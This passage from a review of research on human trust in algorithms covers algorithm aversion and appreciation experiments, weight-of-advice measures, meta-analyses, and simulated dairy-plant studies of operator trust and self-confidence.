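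| Study | Task | Rival to the model | Estimated drop in choosing the model | Drop among those who saw the model win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students | Oneself | 41 points (p < .001) | 33 points (p < .001) |
| 3a | Airline passengers | Oneself | 13 points (p = .030) | 10 points (p = .111) |
| 3b | Airline passengers | Oneself | 16 points (p < .001) | 12 points (p = .002) |
| 4 | Students | A stranger | 24 points (p < .001) | 17 points (p = .022) |

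The drop was larger in the task where the model did little better than a constant guess, as one would expect if people were partly judging the model's quality. The studies also differed in participants and payments, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### People who watched the model win

Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both forecasters (83%) saw the model make smaller errors on average. The share was much lower in Study 1, at 61 of 90, based on the group sizes in the tests. The model's average lead in that study was 3.5 percentiles, but it varied so much from person to person (a standard deviation of 6.1) that about a third of people saw themselves do at least as well as the model. It was reasonable for them to bet on themselves, given what they had seen. The last column of the table excludes such people, which makes the drop smaller in every study but does not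 eliminate it.

In Study 3a, the remaining drop was not statistically significant. Dietvorst and colleagues say they ran Study 3b to make sure Study 3a's findings were not due to chance, because they had seen some weaker results in similar earlier studies. They decided in advance to recruit 1,000 people, and found a drop of about the same size with much stronger statistical support. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the weaker results are a reason to think the airline effect is modest.

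In Studies 1, 3a and 3b, leaving out the people who beat the model also removes the better or luckier forecasters from one group but not the other, so the groups no longer differ only by chance. Study 4 avoids this problem because the human forecasts came from a stranger and didn't depend on the participant's own skill. Its drop of about 17 points is the cleanest evidence that people turn away from a model they have seen outperform the human forecaster.

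### Whether people forgave the human more

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. Their main evidence is a confidence rating from 1 to 5. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.0 and 3.2 in the two groups that had not seen its forecasts, and 2.5 and 2.6 in the two that had. Confidence in the model fell in all four studies. Confidence in the human fell significantly only in Study 4, although the human made larger errors than the model.

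People's numerical estimates show less of a difference. In Study 3b, the control group guessed the model would place 30 of the 50 states perfectly and that they themselves would place 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had watched only the model guessed 15 for it, and people who had watched only themselves guessed 8 for themselves, so both estimates fell by about half. In Study 1, the control group thought the model would come within 5 percentiles 47% of the time. People who had watched only the model said 28%, which was closer to the true figure of about 18%. Seeing the model's errors made their trust better calibrated, but it also made them less likely to choose the model, which was the better forecaster.

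People expected more of the model than of the person at the start, as the perfect automation schema would predict, so their expectations of the model could drop further. This makes it hard to tell whether people judge a machine's errors by a harsher standard or are just more surprised by them. An experiment could separate these explanations only if people started with equal expectations of the machine and the person.

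High expectations can't fully explain why people rejected the model. In Study 1, people who had seen both forecasters estimated on average that the model would come within 5 percentiles of the correct answer 37% of the time and that they themselves would 32% of the time, yet most of them bet on themselves. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. But people answered these questions after betting, so some may have given answers that justified their bet. For the same reason, the statistical evidence that fewer people chose the model partly because they had lost confidence in it is weaker than it looks.

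People in every group thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast, so the data don't support the older explanation that people turn to human judgment because they hope for perfection and think only a human can achieve it. Among those in Study 3b who expected more perfect forecasts from the model than from themselves, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen its forecasts, and 55% still did if they had seen it err.

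Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this has a reason to discount a person's early errors. But Studies 1 and 4 gave no feedback during the ten paid forecasts, so the human had little chance to improve further.

### Changing the rival and allowing adjustments

People may prefer their own judgment, as many students did in the soldier task. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Study 4 support for the model fell even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. People did seem more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, although that compares two separate studies. Overconfidence also matters. Some people in Study 2 earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles, an easier target than usual. They were more confident in their own forecasts than the other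 participants were, and they chose the model less often than people whose pay depended on their average error (p = .003).

The all-or-nothing choice is a more serious limitation, because people who use a decision aid can usually accept its advice in one case and change it in the next. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they had some freedom to change its forecasts. In the first study, 288 people predicted the percentiles of 20 high-school students on a mathematics test. Everyone learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use all the model's forecasts unchanged or none of them, and 32% chose the model. In two other groups, 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% did when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.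 A fourth group received the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

People who chose the model changed its forecasts less than they were allowed to. On average, those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7, and those who could overrule ten forecasts overruled 8.5. People who could change the forecasts freely ended up 8.2 percentiles from the model on average. People in the group that could not change the model's forecasts made their own without seeing the model's, and ended up 18.7 percentiles away.

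The option to adjust also made people more accurate. The group without it made larger errors and earned less than each of the other three groups. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the gain to more people using the model, because those who rejected it were much more likely to make very large errors. The adjustments probably did not help, since earlier research had found that people often make a model's forecasts worse by adjusting them.

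In Study 3 of the same paper, people were about as willing to use the model when they could adjust it only slightly as when they could adjust it more. In Study 4, those who could adjust the model were more satisfied, did not lose confidence in it after it erred, and were more willing to keep using it. In the long run, people were more accurate with limited adjustments than with unlimited ones.

Many people who refuse a model therefore seem to object to giving up all control. People can also reject a model without watching it fail, since the participants behind the 32% figure had only been told its average error. But they did not know their own average error, and an error of 17.5 percentiles may sound bad to someone who would miss by more.

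The control groups in the 2015 experiments knew even less about the model's errors. They were more confident in the model than in the human, which is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms. Still, some people chose not to use the model before seeing it perform, and others still used it afterwards. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion must have important causes besides seeing the algorithm make mistakes.

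### Later evidence on machine errors

Reviewers have generally accepted that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive other people. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, call this "asymmetrical forgiveness" and list it as one of five mechanisms behind algorithm aversion. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites two further studies in support. Renier and colleagues (2021) found that people quickly lose trust in algorithms after an error, regardless of its severity. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) found that people more readily excuse equivalent mistakes by humans.

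The perfect automation schema is a less secure explanation. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that recent research contradicts the earlier evidence for it. To resolve the conflict, they had people do a simulated X-ray task with help from a source labelled as an AI, an expert or a novice.

Some later experiments measured algorithm aversion without showing anyone a mistake. Filiz, Judek and colleagues, in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, told students that an algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and a human expert 60%, and paid them €4 if the one they chose succeeded. The odds and the pay were the same whether the service was driving, reading medical scans, assessing criminal cases, matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. People rejected the algorithm more often when the stakes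 were high, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Since everyone knew both success rates, not knowing the human's error rate can't explain these choices, though it might in the adjustment study.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no aversion in a preregistered experiment. Participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and did not systematically favour the human answers. This result is consistent with the 2015 studies, because the experiment tested the effect of a label, and participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model err were not averse to it either.

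Direct checks of the 2015 finding are harder to find. Study 3b was a replication, but by the same team. *Reproducing the original findings* redoes that study's analysis from the original data, which can catch calculation errors but can't show whether new participants would behave the same way. Some evidence also suggests that aversion fades with experience. Filiz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they gave feedback after every decision to study how algorithm aversion decreased over time. People in the 2015 studies made a single choice after 10 or 15 examples, so they had no chance to change their minds.

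Researchers have also begun to use language models as subjects. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated how much they trusted a human and an algorithm on various tasks. On average, larger models rated the human 15.7 points higher than the algorithm, and smaller models rated the human 21.2 points higher. Models rated an "expert algorithm" as more trustworthy than an "algorithm", and an "LLM agent" as less trustworthy. These ratings may reflect what people have written about algorithms, but they don't show how people react to seeing an algorithm fail.

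*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems that they knew or saw to be more accurate. The advice in such experiments came in fixed forms, such as a yes/no cue or a short text, whereas language models can converse with their users. A conversation gives people more evidence of how competent the adviser is, which could help them judge how much to trust it. But the adviser can also use rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority, which could make people trust it more than its accuracy warrants.

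## Experiments that measure how far advice moves an estimate

People can also move their own estimate part of the way towards advice, and experiments in which they bet on one forecaster or another cannot measure this. Researchers study it with a design called the judge-advisor system, in which a person makes a numerical estimate, sees advice and then makes a final estimate. To study reactions to algorithms, experimenters show everyone the same number, but tell some people, chosen at random, that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person.

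The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 pounds and settles on 152. They have moved 9 of the 20 pounds between their first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.45. It would be 0 if they had kept their first guess and 1 if they had copied the advice.

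### How much weight advice deserves

The measure works badly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the first guess had been 161 pounds, a final answer of 160 would give a weight of −0.5 and an answer of 166 would give 2.5, although both are small changes. If the first guess had been 163, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers often count values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. This keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average, but it also treats someone who moved away from the advice as having ignored it.

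An average can also obscure differences between individuals. An average weight of 0.45 could mean that everyone moved a little less than halfway to the advice, or that 45% of people copied it and the rest ignored it.

A high weight doesn't show that people used the advice well, because the right weight depends on how accurate the advice is compared with the first estimate. Suppose that people's errors are independent of one another, are as likely to be too high as too low, and have the same variance, σ². If the advice is the average of *n* other people's estimates, its variance is σ²/*n*. Someone who gives it a weight of *w* can expect a squared error of

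(1 − *w*)²σ² + *w*²σ²/*n*,

which is smallest when *w* = *n*/(*n* + 1). Advice from one other person therefore deserves a weight of 0.5, and the average of 100 people deserves 0.99. Real errors are rarely independent, so these figures are only a guide.

People usually give advice less weight than this. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. No other feature of the people or tasks independently predicted the overall weight. A label such as "algorithm" or "expert" might therefore matter mainly as a hint about quality.

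Sunstein and Gaffe point out that algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation can each be sensible or mistaken, and that one often can't tell which without knowing how accurate the algorithm is.

### Early experiments that changed the label

Researchers had compared the two labels for years before the term "algorithm appreciation" existed. Some of the first evidence came from expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave 84 people advice with the same arguments under different labels. People thought the expert systems were more objective and rational than human advisers. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. According to Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, the problems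 were logic problems, and people agreed more with an argument when it carried the expert system's label. The study measured agreement and opinions of the adviser, so it doesn't show how far the label would have moved a numerical estimate. Dijkstra (1999) then studied agreement with wrong advice in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*.

Promberger and Baron (2006), in *Do patients trust computers?*, asked people to imagine being patients deciding whether to have an operation. They were more likely to follow a recommendation from a doctor than one from a computer program. They said they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they went against it, and a doctor's recommendation relieved them of more responsibility than a computer's. This difference statistically accounted for part of the preference for the doctor. In a second study, people trusted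 the doctor more to make a good recommendation, and they were keener to decide for themselves when the advice came from a computer.

Responsibility is a motive that has little to do with accuracy. Someone might think the two sources equally good and still prefer the doctor, because a bad outcome is easier to live with if a doctor recommended the operation. But people in these studies also trusted the doctor more, and doctors have training that a nameless program may lack. Logg and her co-authors object that nobody knows how much weight a single expert deserves, so it is hard to say whether the imaginary patients trusted the computer too little.

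In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied how people adjusted forecasts of share prices. In their first study, two groups received the same advice, a single predicted price and a range. One group thought a human expert had made the forecasts, and the other thought a statistical method had. People adjusted their own forecasts more when they believed the advice came from the expert. Since the advice was identical, the difference was due only to the label. The label "expert" also implies quality, though, so the result may not carry over to advice from an ordinary person.

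### Algorithms against other ordinary people

Logg and her co-authors compared how far people follow advice attributed to an algorithm and advice attributed to ordinary people. In their first experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, before and after seeing advice of 163 pounds. The true weight was 164. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and because averaging is a simple algorithm, the experimenters could truthfully attribute the number either to people or to an algorithm. Participants who saw the algorithm label moved their estimates 45% of the way to the advice, and those who saw the human label moved theirs 30%. Confidence rose by about 9 points on a 100-point scale with the algorithm label and by 4 or 5 points with the human label.

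Individual weights varied widely in the algorithm group, with a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with the 0.29 expected if weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Many people therefore probably either stayed near their first guess or moved most of the way to the advice, and the average weight of 0.45 doesn't describe a typical person.

The researchers repeated the comparison with other tasks. People forecast where songs would place on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart, or predicted how a stranger would rate a possible date. The table gives the average weights.

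| Task | People compared | Human source | Weight with algorithm label | Weight with human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 275 participants combined | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Weight from a photograph, repeated | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
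| Age, by eye | 671 | One participant out of 314 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The song and attraction results are the most striking because people had a good reason to give the human advice weight. Its label described it as the combined views of 275 or 48 people, while the other label mentioned only "an algorithm". In the last two rows, the human source was a single person, so people who assumed that the algorithm used more data were right to give it more weight.

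Logg and her co-authors described the attraction task to 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgment, and asked them to predict the results, with better odds of winning $100 for accurate predictions. The academics expected participants to give 14 points more weight to advice with the human label, but participants had given more weight to advice with the algorithm label.

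In the age task, Logg and colleagues also compared the weights people gave to advice with the best possible weights. The best weight was 0.5 for the human advice, which came from one randomly chosen person, and almost 1 for the algorithm's advice, which drew on 314 people. People gave the human advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice 0.34, which were too low by 0.26 and 0.66. People can therefore show algorithm appreciation, giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, and still rely on the algorithm too little.

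### When the rival is one's own judgment

Weight of advice can't measure whether people prefer an algorithm's estimate to their own, because it requires advice from another source. Logg and her co-authors therefore borrowed the airline-passenger task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but didn't show participants how the model had performed. The 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves.

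Support for the model seems to have fallen when the rival was the participant's own estimate because people thought better of themselves than of a stranger, rather than because they thought worse of the model. Average confidence in the model was 3.8 when the rival was another participant and 3.7 when it was the person themselves, a difference that may be due to chance. Average confidence was 2.9 in people's own estimates and 2.5 in another participant's.

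The 66% figure is less certain than the difference between the two groups, because the share of people who initially prefer the model varies between samples. In the original experiment with this task, about half of the people who had not seen the model perform preferred it to their own judgment. In the replication, most people preferred the model under the same conditions.

### Professional forecasters

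Another experiment compared 301 people recruited online with 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors. All received advice on the weight in the photograph and on the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice on the events came from a public forecasting tournament, but was labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people.

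The online participants gave the algorithm more weight than the human, while the professionals gave little weight to either. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between tasks, Rebholz (2023) also finds that experts take less advice than laypeople and treat the two sources alike. The professionals' behaviour is better described as reluctance to take any advice than as algorithm aversion. They also differed from the online participants in sex and age (67 of the 70 were men, and they were seven years older on average), so professional experience may not fully explain their reluctance.

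Logg and her co-authors conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors of the probabilities given to an event happening and to it not happening. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Among people who received the algorithm's advice, the professionals had worse scores than the laypeople, but among those who received human advice, the two groups were about equally accurate.

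But the quality of the advice varied widely. It gave Tesla's target a 20% chance, and Tesla missed it, for a score of 0.08. It gave Britain's departure process a 54% chance of starting in time, which it did, for a score of 0.42. It gave the cyber sanctions a 12% chance, and they came two days before the deadline, for a score of 1.55. The average is 0.68, worse than answering 50% every time. Three events, one with very poor advice, are too few to show what professionals generally lose by ignoring good advice.

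### How people can both prefer and reject algorithms

People's willingness to use algorithms in these experiments is compatible with the earlier studies, in which they abandoned a better model, because the two groups of studies differ in several ways. The best-supported explanation is that Logg's participants saw only a label for the source of the advice, while many of Dietvorst's had watched the model make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this difference directly. Logg and her co-authors also cite Prahl and Van Swol (2017), whose participants readily relied on algorithmic advice until they saw the algorithm err.

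The second difference is whether the algorithm competes with another person or with oneself. People were randomly assigned to one rival or the other, so the fall from 88% to 66% tests this difference directly. Self-regard reduced support for the algorithm, but most people still chose it over themselves, so self-regard alone would not have produced a majority against it.

There is less direct evidence comparing partial with total reliance. In the adjustment experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, people were far more willing to use a model if they could change its forecasts a little. Those experiments had no human adviser, so they don't show whether partial use helps an algorithm more than it would help a person. A proper test would randomly assign people to a human or algorithmic adviser, and also to an all-or-nothing choice or free adjustment. Logg and her co-authors let 52 people choose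 between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 chose the algorithm. However, all of them could still decide how far to follow the advice.

People's preferences about advisers may also poorly predict how much weight they give the advice. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, which reports two studies of geopolitical forecasts, people said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they liked a combination of the two best. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to how the advice compared with their own view, including how far it was from their first estimate.

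Researchers have suggested that people accept algorithms on objective questions but not on personal ones. In earlier studies, people relied more on friends than on recommender programs for books, films and jokes. Logg's tasks became more subjective, from body weight to songs to romance, but the extra weight people gave the algorithm's advice did not clearly fall. Even in the romance task, though, people judged what somebody else would like, so it didn't test advice about their own tastes. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Longoni and Cian as evidence that the uptake of AI advice does depend on the domain.

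The advisers' expertise helps explain the early studies' results. The doctor and the share-price expert were specialists, while Logg's human advisers were mostly other participants. Many people may rank a human expert above a computer and a computer above a stranger. Hou and Jung (2021), cited in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, found stronger algorithm appreciation when the algorithm showed signs of expertise, which is consistent with people using labels to judge quality.

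### Reviews of aversion and appreciation

Reviewers have since pooled hundreds of comparisons between humans and machines. They usually express results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In Logg's weight and attraction tasks, *d* was 0.42 and 0.44 in favour of the algorithm.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six co-authors, covers 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The researchers proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for the decision to be tailored to them. People preferred AI in contexts that met both conditions (*d* = 0.27) and humans in the rest (*d* = −0.50). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than one of the human about 58% of the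 time in the first case and 36% in the second.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples where they resist it. The imaginary patients who preferred a doctor fit this account well. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate results with eight outliers removed. People were averse to AI when it was less capable or the task was personal, and no more averse when both were true. The average was −0.43 where AI was capable but the task was personal, −0.47 where the task was impersonal but AI was less capable, and −0.36 where the task was personal and AI was less capable.

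The researchers also tried simpler distinctions, such as how much a task involves logic or emotion. None of the combinations they tested significantly predicted appreciation. This counts against a general rule that people like algorithms for analytical work and dislike them for emotional work.

According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, so the ratings may not match what the participants thought. Results also varied widely between studies. Even where AI met both conditions, the researchers' 80% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the true effect in four out of five new studies, ran from −0.14 to 0.67. A new experiment under those conditions could therefore find mild aversion.

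Appreciation was stronger when researchers measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and when different people judged the human and the AI rather than the same people judging both. It was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms. People were more appreciative in countries with low unemployment, and more averse in countries with more education and internet use. Comparisons between countries can't show which of their many differences is responsible.

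*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) reviewed consumer research and found a small average preference for humans (*d* = −0.21) across 440 effects from 76,142 people. The preference was weaker in more realistic studies and has shrunk over time, falling close to zero in the most recent years for judgments of performance and competence. Only 67 of the 440 effects concerned behaviour, so the average mostly describes what people think of AI rather than how far they follow it. In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, a larger review of 943 effects from 327 marketing studies, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) also found mixed results, with customers who may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but value their performance.

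AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a further meta-analysis, which separated people who judge advice as bystanders from people who must decide whether to follow it. Those who had to decide strongly preferred human advice. Logg's participants also had to act on the advice, but they gave the algorithm more weight, so having to act does not always lead people to prefer human advice. The kind of human adviser may also affect which advice people prefer.

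Changing how people interact with an algorithm can also reduce their aversion to it. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found a small average benefit of 0.23. In an experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues (2025), cited in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, warnings and endorsements helped people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases.

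## Simulated process plants and control panels: trust, self-confidence and monitoring

Most of the experiments described so far recorded how people reacted to an algorithm they had known for only a few minutes. People who work with automation may use the same machine for years, and any fault can change their opinion of it. To study such changes, engineering psychologists built simulated factories and cockpits and had people run them for hours. The operators could usually choose between automatic and manual control. The experimenters planned the faults in advance, recorded how much the operators used the automation, and repeatedly asked them how much they trusted it.

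Repeated ratings can show when trust falls, how long it takes to recover and whether people's use of the machine changes as their trust does. The results apply less directly to advice, because an automatic controller usually does the work itself instead of recommending what the operator should do.

### A dairy with faulty pumps

Muir and Moray used a simulated milk-pasteurising plant in two experiments published in 1996. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the simulation and described how it worked in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). A pump sends raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85°C is pasteurised. Cooler milk goes back to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator sets the heating by hand, but can either type in the pump rate or let an automatic controller match it to the flow of milk into the plant. The aim is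 to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the vat.

Operators ran nine versions of the plant, combining three kinds of pump with three kinds of display. The pump could deliver exactly what the operator requested, too much by a constant amount (10% in Lee's version), or an amount that varied at random. The display of the pump's rate could be accurate, constantly too high, or randomly wrong. After each run, operators rated how much they trusted the pump and rated qualities such as its competence.

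Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Trust fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. This can be reasonable, because an operator who sees a pump misbehave harmlessly has learned something about it, and the next fault may do damage. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components or other systems.

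Operators used automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. These are correlations, and Muir and Moray could vary the faults but not trust itself. A fault might also directly change what operators do, for example by making manual control the more effective option.

### The order in which trust develops

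Muir expected trust in machines to develop like trust between people. In Rempel and colleagues' theory of close relationships, people first rely on a partner's predictability, then on their dependability, and finally on faith that the partner will remain caring in an uncertain future. For a pump, predictability means that it behaves consistently, dependability means that the operator can count on it, and faith means believing that it will cope with new situations. Muir and Moray's results suggested the reverse order. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. This order is plausible, since a beginner has little evidence about how the pump behaves.

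Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) could not reproduce this order in *Revisiting human-machine trust*. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Jieun Lee's thesis gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan took part, but three let the plant crash, which left nine to analyse. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each quality accounted for by itself.

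| When operators rated the pump | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| First training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| Last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| Main experiment, plant without faults | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Nine people are too few to separate qualities that tend to rise and fall together. At two of the four points, ratings of predictability and dependability were so closely related that Lee had to analyse them separately. The wording of the questions may also have favoured dependability, because one asked how far operators could count on the pump to do its job, which is close to asking how far they trusted it.

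The same research group then ran two more experiments, the second with engineering students like those in the original study. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that dependability was again the best predictor at first, and that predictability and faith became important later. The replications therefore support neither the order Muir predicted nor the one Muir and Moray found.

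FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the 2021 replication as failed. That verdict fits Muir and Moray's finding about the order in which trust develops better than it fits their other findings. In Lee's data, operators who trusted the pump more still used its automatic mode more (a correlation of .31) and made fewer manual adjustments (−.48). These correlations pool 36 runs from each of nine people, so they are less certain than correlations from 324 independent observations would be.

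The effects of faults were harder to reproduce. Average trust was about 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one, but the pump's own errors had no significant overall effect. Some operators could not identify the errors. Lee had set the usual pump rate at 20 litres per second, while a diagram in the original paper showed 80, so a 10% error was only 2 litres per second instead of 8.

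Lee's operators also used the automatic pump 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original study. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, but the plants, students and countries also differed. The 64% average is close to the behavior of few of the operators, since three of the nine used only manual control, three used only the automatic pump, and the other three must have averaged about 92% automatic use. The thesis gives the difference between the two studies as *d* = 23.67, apparently calculated from the averages for the nine versions of the plant, which hardly varied. An effect that large would be impossible in a comparison of individual operators.

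### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray (1992) tracked trust over a longer series of runs on a similar plant. (John Lee later co-wrote the Lee and See review.) Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the design in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. People completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each one. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed.

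Lee and Moray built a model that predicts trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. A simplified version is

*T*ₜ = *c* + *φT*ₜ₋₁ + *aP*ₜ − *bF*ₜ,

where *T* is trust, *P* is output, and *F* is 1 during a fault and 0 otherwise. The constant *φ* determines how much of the previous trial's trust carries over. Suppose that *φ* is 0.6 and that a single fault lowers trust by 2 points. If output is unaffected, trust will be 1.2 points below its usual level on the next trial, then 0.7 and then 0.4. A model of this kind can therefore explain why a brief fault affects trust for several trials.

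Jieun Lee's thesis describes Lee and Moray's participants as regaining some, but not all, of their lost trust while a fault continued. The simplified version predicts instead that trust will keep falling until it levels off. The participants may have learned to work around the fault. An operator who knows what a faulty pump will do can still run the plant, so trust in a machine may depend on whether its faults are manageable as well as on how many it has.

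Later studies disagree about whether trust recovers fully. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) studied drivers in an automated car that occasionally required them to take over. The drivers' trust dipped just after a takeover request but otherwise kept rising as the car drove without errors. The request warned them that the automation had reached its limit, whereas the dairy's operators had to discover the faulty pump themselves. This may help explain why the drivers' trust recovered so well, but the studies differ in many other ways.

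Yang and colleagues tracked trust in an aid that gave advice during a memory test. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures, then chose the picture they had seen before from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they answered, saw the aid's recommendation, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and answered again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

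The aid's mistakes lowered trust more than its successes raised it. When the aid made a mistake, people lost more trust if their own final answer was also wrong than if they avoided the error, although the aid had performed equally badly in both cases. A success raised trust more if the person's own first answer had been wrong. People seem to have judged the aid partly by what it did for them on that trial, not just by how often it was right.

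Mistakes can affect trust more than successes do even when people are unbiased. Yang and colleagues describe a model that represents trust by a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. In its simplest form, a person counts the aid's successes and failures, and their trust is the share of successes. After 8 successes and 2 failures, trust is 0.80. One more success raises it to 9/11, or 0.82, but one more failure lowers it to 8/11, or 0.73. The failure has four times the effect because failures are rarer, even though the person gives every trial equal weight. After 80 successes and 20 failures, another failure would lower trust only to 0.79. To show that people overreact to mistakes, an experimenter would have to find that trust falls further than such a count would justify.

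### Trust compared with self-confidence

Muir and Moray linked the use of automation to trust, but operators also have to consider the alternative of doing the job by hand. For his 1992 dissertation under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee therefore asked people running the dairy how confident they were in their own manual control, as well as how much they trusted the automatic controllers. Lee and Moray published the resulting account in 1994. Its basic rule is that people use automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse is true.

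Suppose an operator rates trust in the pump's controller at 7 out of 10 and confidence in manual control at 5. Trust is higher than self-confidence, so the operator leaves the controller on. A fault then lowers trust to 4, which is below self-confidence, and the operator switches to manual control. A second operator's trust also falls from 7 to 4, but this operator's self-confidence is only 3, so trust is still higher and the second operator keeps using the controller.

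Operators did not follow the rule exactly. Some favoured manual or automatic control more than their ratings would suggest, so Lee's statistical model included individual biases. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. The model was also autoregressive, meaning it used earlier values in the series to predict later ones. Operators who seldom switch are easy to predict this way, so the high percentages do not measure the effect of trust and self-confidence alone. In a further experiment with different faults, the result was reproduced and the biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation.

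Subtracting self-confidence from trust assumes that the two ratings share a scale, but a trust rating of 7 for a pump may not be equivalent to a self-confidence rating of 7. Still, the rule would explain why participants in Logg and colleagues' study were less willing to choose a model over themselves than over a stranger, and why the students in Sieck and Arkes's last experiment used the equation more after seeing their own scores.

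More recently, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they underestimated the AI. If so, showing people how well they perform without AI may do more to correct under-reliance than telling them how good the AI is.

### People who watch an automated monitor

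In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes two tasks that automation leaves to the operator: monitoring the system, and taking over or calling a more experienced operator when it goes wrong. Operators in John Lee's simulated dairy, like those in Muir and Moray's, checked the automation more often if they distrusted it. Aviation researchers worried about the opposite case, which they called complacency, in which crews trust an automated system and check it less often than its failure rate warrants.

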